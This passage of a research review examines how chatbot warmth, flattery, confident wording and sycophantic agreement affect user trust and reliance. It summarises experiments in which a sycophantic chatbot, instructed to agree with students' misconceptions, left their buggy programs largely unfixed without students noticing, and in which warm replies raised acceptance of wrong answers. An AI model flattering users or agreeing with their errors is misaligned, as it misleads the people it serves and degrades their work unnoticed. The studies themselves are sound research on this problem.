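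The evidence for this pattern is modest. The combined effect of tone and agreement is significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the standard errors, neither difference in the table would be significant on its own. Participants also hardly noticed the change of tone. They rated the complimentary model 4.97 for friendliness and praise, and the neutral one 4.81.

Praise also made the model seem more like a person present in the conversation, which raised trust. A warm tone can therefore help or hurt a model's credibility, depending on what the model says. If the pattern is real, people are most likely to be misled by agreement without obvious flattery, so they can't rely on a gushing tone as a warning.

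Evidence from personal conflicts therefore supports the explanation based on agreement, but people may be reacting mainly to disagreement, and obvious flattery can backfire. None of these experiments measured trust and accuracy on the same factual answers.

### Confident wording and longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements with an answer key. The researchers showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, each with a short explanation. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The questions came from MMLU and TriviaQA.

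On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from all levels of the model's internal confidence, so the models got only 50 to 55% of the MMLU questions right. This may explain part of the overestimate, because someone used to better answers could overestimate the model here without being especially gullible.

People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions doesn't explain this as easily. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. With the ordinary explanations, people's ratings scored 59 to 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78% on the same questions, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

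In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether explanations began by describing the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People gave much higher estimates of the chance that an answer was right when the model was described as sure. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, people gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was.

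Few participants could correct the model from their own knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

When the researchers selected the cases where the model's wording matched its internal confidence, people estimated its reliability more accurately. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one.

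These results strongly support one part of the confidence explanation, that people believe an answer more when it sounds sure. There is less evidence that friendly users get surer answers. In the earlier test on three small models, approval raised stated confidence only slightly more than an irrelevant remark did. The evidence that friendly users get longer answers is no stronger. An interviewee in TechRadar suggests that chatbots may give polite users more detail, but the warm models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained wrote shorter replies than the original models.

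### Mistakes that novices don't notice

People can judge a worse assistant to be as good as a better one. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, in varying order. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes about the student's misconceptions, but only the sycophantic one was instructed to agree.

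The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% is the faulty original and 100% is a version with every error fixed. Students improved their programs by an average of 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). They asked the two chatbots similar proportions of misconceived questions and relied on both to a similar extent, but they spent much more of their time following bad advice when using the sycophantic one.

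Students' ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the chatbots. In interviews, 17 of the 24 students (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy. Twelve of these had noticed no difference at all, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations.

Some students blamed themselves for problems with the sycophantic chatbot. One thought the session had gone badly because they had asked irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked for any. A user who reasons this way can get a poor result without thinking less of the model.

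The students did notice some of the difference, since they felt that they had improved the program more with the corrective chatbot and that it had given them more alternative ideas. The study had only 24 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference in perceived reliability. A separate model with access to the solutions had also identified the students' misconceptions for the corrective chatbot, an advantage that ordinary chatbots lack.

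This is good evidence that novices can miss the effects of agreement, at least in a short and difficult task. It is weaker evidence about warmth, because the researchers varied agreement and tried to keep the chatbots otherwise alike. Sycophancy only kept the ratings from falling when the help got worse, and didn't raise them above the corrective chatbot's.

### Does a warm tone reduce checking?

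Yazan and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth on factual questions while keeping its answers the same. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. About half the participants saw neutral replies. The others saw those replies rewritten with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line.

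To check, participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use another AI system. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. At least once during the task, 87% of participants wrote to the chatbot or opened a page.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked, but the estimates are very imprecise. For ordinary websites, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.1 to about 3, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

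The biggest differences were between people. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these sites. They also did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers measured trust after the task, so participants' experience with the chatbot may have influenced it.

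People were more likely to accept a wrong answer from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. The estimated odds were about twice as high (95% interval 1.1 to 3.9 times, p = 0.030). For someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, doubling the odds would raise that chance to about 57%.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads people to rely too much on the chatbot, but it may have made them more willing to accept its answers in general, right or wrong. Warmth raised the odds of accepting a right answer 1.9 times, almost as much as for a wrong one, though the increase for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The study gives no sign that warmth made people especially bad at spotting errors. With right and wrong answers combined, warmth had no significant effect on agreement (p = 0.077) or on the participants' own accuracy.

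The answer key was also disputable on one question, which asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 as correct and had the chatbot suggest 2000 as the wrong answer, but they acknowledge that sources disagree and that the answer depends on the legal wording.

Only seven participants mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided whom to believe. One wrote that the chatbot's enthusiasm and the information it gave "made me trust it". Another complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers take this as a sign that warmth influences people without their noticing, although participants might also have left it out because it had little influence on them.

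*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the same team's second experiment, varied how warm the replies were and how closely they fitted the user's background. Among 407 people, neither had an indirect effect through trust. This counts against the simple explanation that warmth builds trust, which then leads people to rely on the answer, though a warm style could still influence people directly.

### Stated trust and actual influence

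What people say about a model can also change without any clear change in its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation that gave one of three messages:

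- the chatbot is AI, not human
- the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong
- the chatbot may do this, and it has been shown to harm relationships and well-being

The first label made no detectable difference. The two warnings about agreement lowered trust and perceived objectivity, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They didn't make people feel less understood or cared for.

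Neither warning significantly reduced people's belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship. The title is a little too definite about this, because a small but useful reduction in that belief remains possible. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, and the 95% intervals for the two warnings allow reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20.

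Trust ratings are therefore a doubtful guide to how much people rely on a model. *Personalized to Persuade* also supports this conclusion, since people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the chatbot's competence less but relied on it more. Studies that measure only ratings can't show whether a model has changed what people believe or do.

This, together with the results on novices and on wrong answers, gives reasonable support to the explanation based on unnoticed errors. People do miss errors, and a general warning may do little to protect them. The evidence on warmth comes mainly from one experiment with six questions, in which warmth had no clear effect on checking.

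### Better answers and fuller context

The experiments on people provide little evidence about whether friendly users get better answers. In earlier tests with answer keys, politeness, praise and emotional wording had little average benefit, so better answers are unlikely to explain a general impression that friendliness helps. Friendly wording could still have improved a particular answer, since a change of wording can alter the answer to a single question.

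Timing may make such successes look more meaningful than they are, because people may change their tone after a bad answer. If a model gets a certain question right half the time, a second attempt after a wrong answer has a 50% chance of success whatever the user's tone. Someone who adds "please" before the second attempt could easily credit the politeness for a correct answer. No experiment described here measured how often this happens.

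Valdez's suggestion about richer prompts is different because it would make users' impression correct even if tone had no effect. For example, a user might ask "Which painkiller is safe?" or "Could you please help me choose a painkiller for my mother? She is 70 and takes warfarin." The second message is more polite, but it also mentions a blood thinner that makes some common painkillers dangerous. A model can give safer advice because of that detail, even if the user states it rudely.

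Most of the controlled tests in earlier sections couldn't detect this benefit, because the researchers kept the question the same and changed only the tone. Friendly users could therefore still get better answers in daily life, even if adding "please" to the same question makes no difference. Two students in the study by Bo and colleagues said that a positive tone encouraged them to ask questions, which is one way a pleasant conversation could bring out more information. But this is only anecdotal, and none of the experiments compared how much relevant detail friendly and curt users give.

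Researchers could test this by taking real messages from both kinds of user, removing the courtesies from the friendly messages while keeping every detail, and adding courtesies to the curt ones. They would then grade the answers to the original and edited versions of both. If context is the cause, changing the courtesies will not affect the grades, and the friendly users' messages will still get better answers.
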